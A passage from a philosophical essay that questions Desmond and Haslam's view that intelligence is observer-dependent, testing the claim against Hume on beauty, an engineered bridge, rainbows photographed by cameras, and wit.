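The key shows that the men could taste leather and iron, but not that these spoil the wine. Similarly, a ruler could confirm that a critic has noticed a slight asymmetry in a face, but no measurement could show that the face would be more beautiful without it. But engineers can test both parts of an expert's judgement about Ines's bridge. They can check that she braced it with triangles, and they can load models with and without triangles to find out whether the triangles make it stronger.

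Hume also accepted that good critics may differ without either being at fault, as when a young man prefers a passionate poet and an older one prefers a philosophical writer. Private taste in faces could be like this. Expert engineers may also disagree, but if one says a bridge will hold and another says it won't, one of them is wrong.

A panel of judges for intelligence also faces a circularity like the one that worried Wheeler. Critics don't have to be beautiful to judge beauty, but Hume requires them to have good sense, so we would need a way to tell who is intelligent before we could choose the panel. We could test how well the candidates solve problems, but then we could give everyone else the same test and do without the panel.

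### The rainbow

Desmond and Haslam also compare intelligence with a rainbow, which they consider real but "inherently a matter of perspective". To see one, a person needs a fairly low sun behind her and water drops in front of her. Two people standing side by side receive light from different drops, so strictly speaking each sees a different rainbow.

But a camera on a tripod can photograph a rainbow when nobody is there. The arc depends on a position, which a camera can occupy as well as a person can. In this respect, a rainbow is relative to a standard, like speed. However, how its colours look, and where one ends and the next begins, does depend on observers. Desmond and Haslam point out that seeing the colours as we do takes human eyes, and that people disagree about whether turquoise is blue or green.

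The comparison therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Choosing goals and environments is like choosing where to put the camera, and neither choice makes the result depend on what anyone thinks of it. Dividing intelligence into kinds, such as a chess grandmaster's and a diplomat's, is more like naming colours. People could draw the boundaries elsewhere without changing how well the grandmaster plays.

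Desmond and Haslam may be right that intelligence isn't a single thing in the head, but it doesn't follow that intelligence exists only for observers. A rainbow isn't a single object that someone could touch either, yet a camera can record one with nobody watching. Desmond and Haslam write that intelligence is real "because it's real to us". That would be a good explanation of why money is real, but not of why rainbows are. By the same reasoning, phlogiston would have been real as long as chemists believed in it.

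### Where the analogy holds

The analogy holds best for qualities, such as wit, that some people include in intelligence and that consist in other people's reactions. A joke isn't funny if nobody could ever find it funny, just as Clara's face isn't beautiful if nobody could ever be attracted to it. If a community regards wit as part of intelligence, then that part of intelligence depends on observers. Even so, a comedian's skill at predicting what will make an audience laugh doesn't depend on whether the audience thinks she is clever.

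It also holds, to some extent, for which abilities people call intelligence, because what interests them and what they admire influence that choice, as they influence fashions in beauty.

The comparison with attractiveness fails for abilities like Ines's, where something other than a judge's response determines success. Desmond and Haslam seem to accept that there are such abilities. They want researchers to study how animals and machines solve problems in their own surroundings, and they write that a "planet full of problem-solving life exists apart from humans". They would rather not call this intelligence, because they think the word carries too many human expectations. That is a reason to choose the word carefully, but it doesn't show that a slime mould needs an observer to find its way through a maze.
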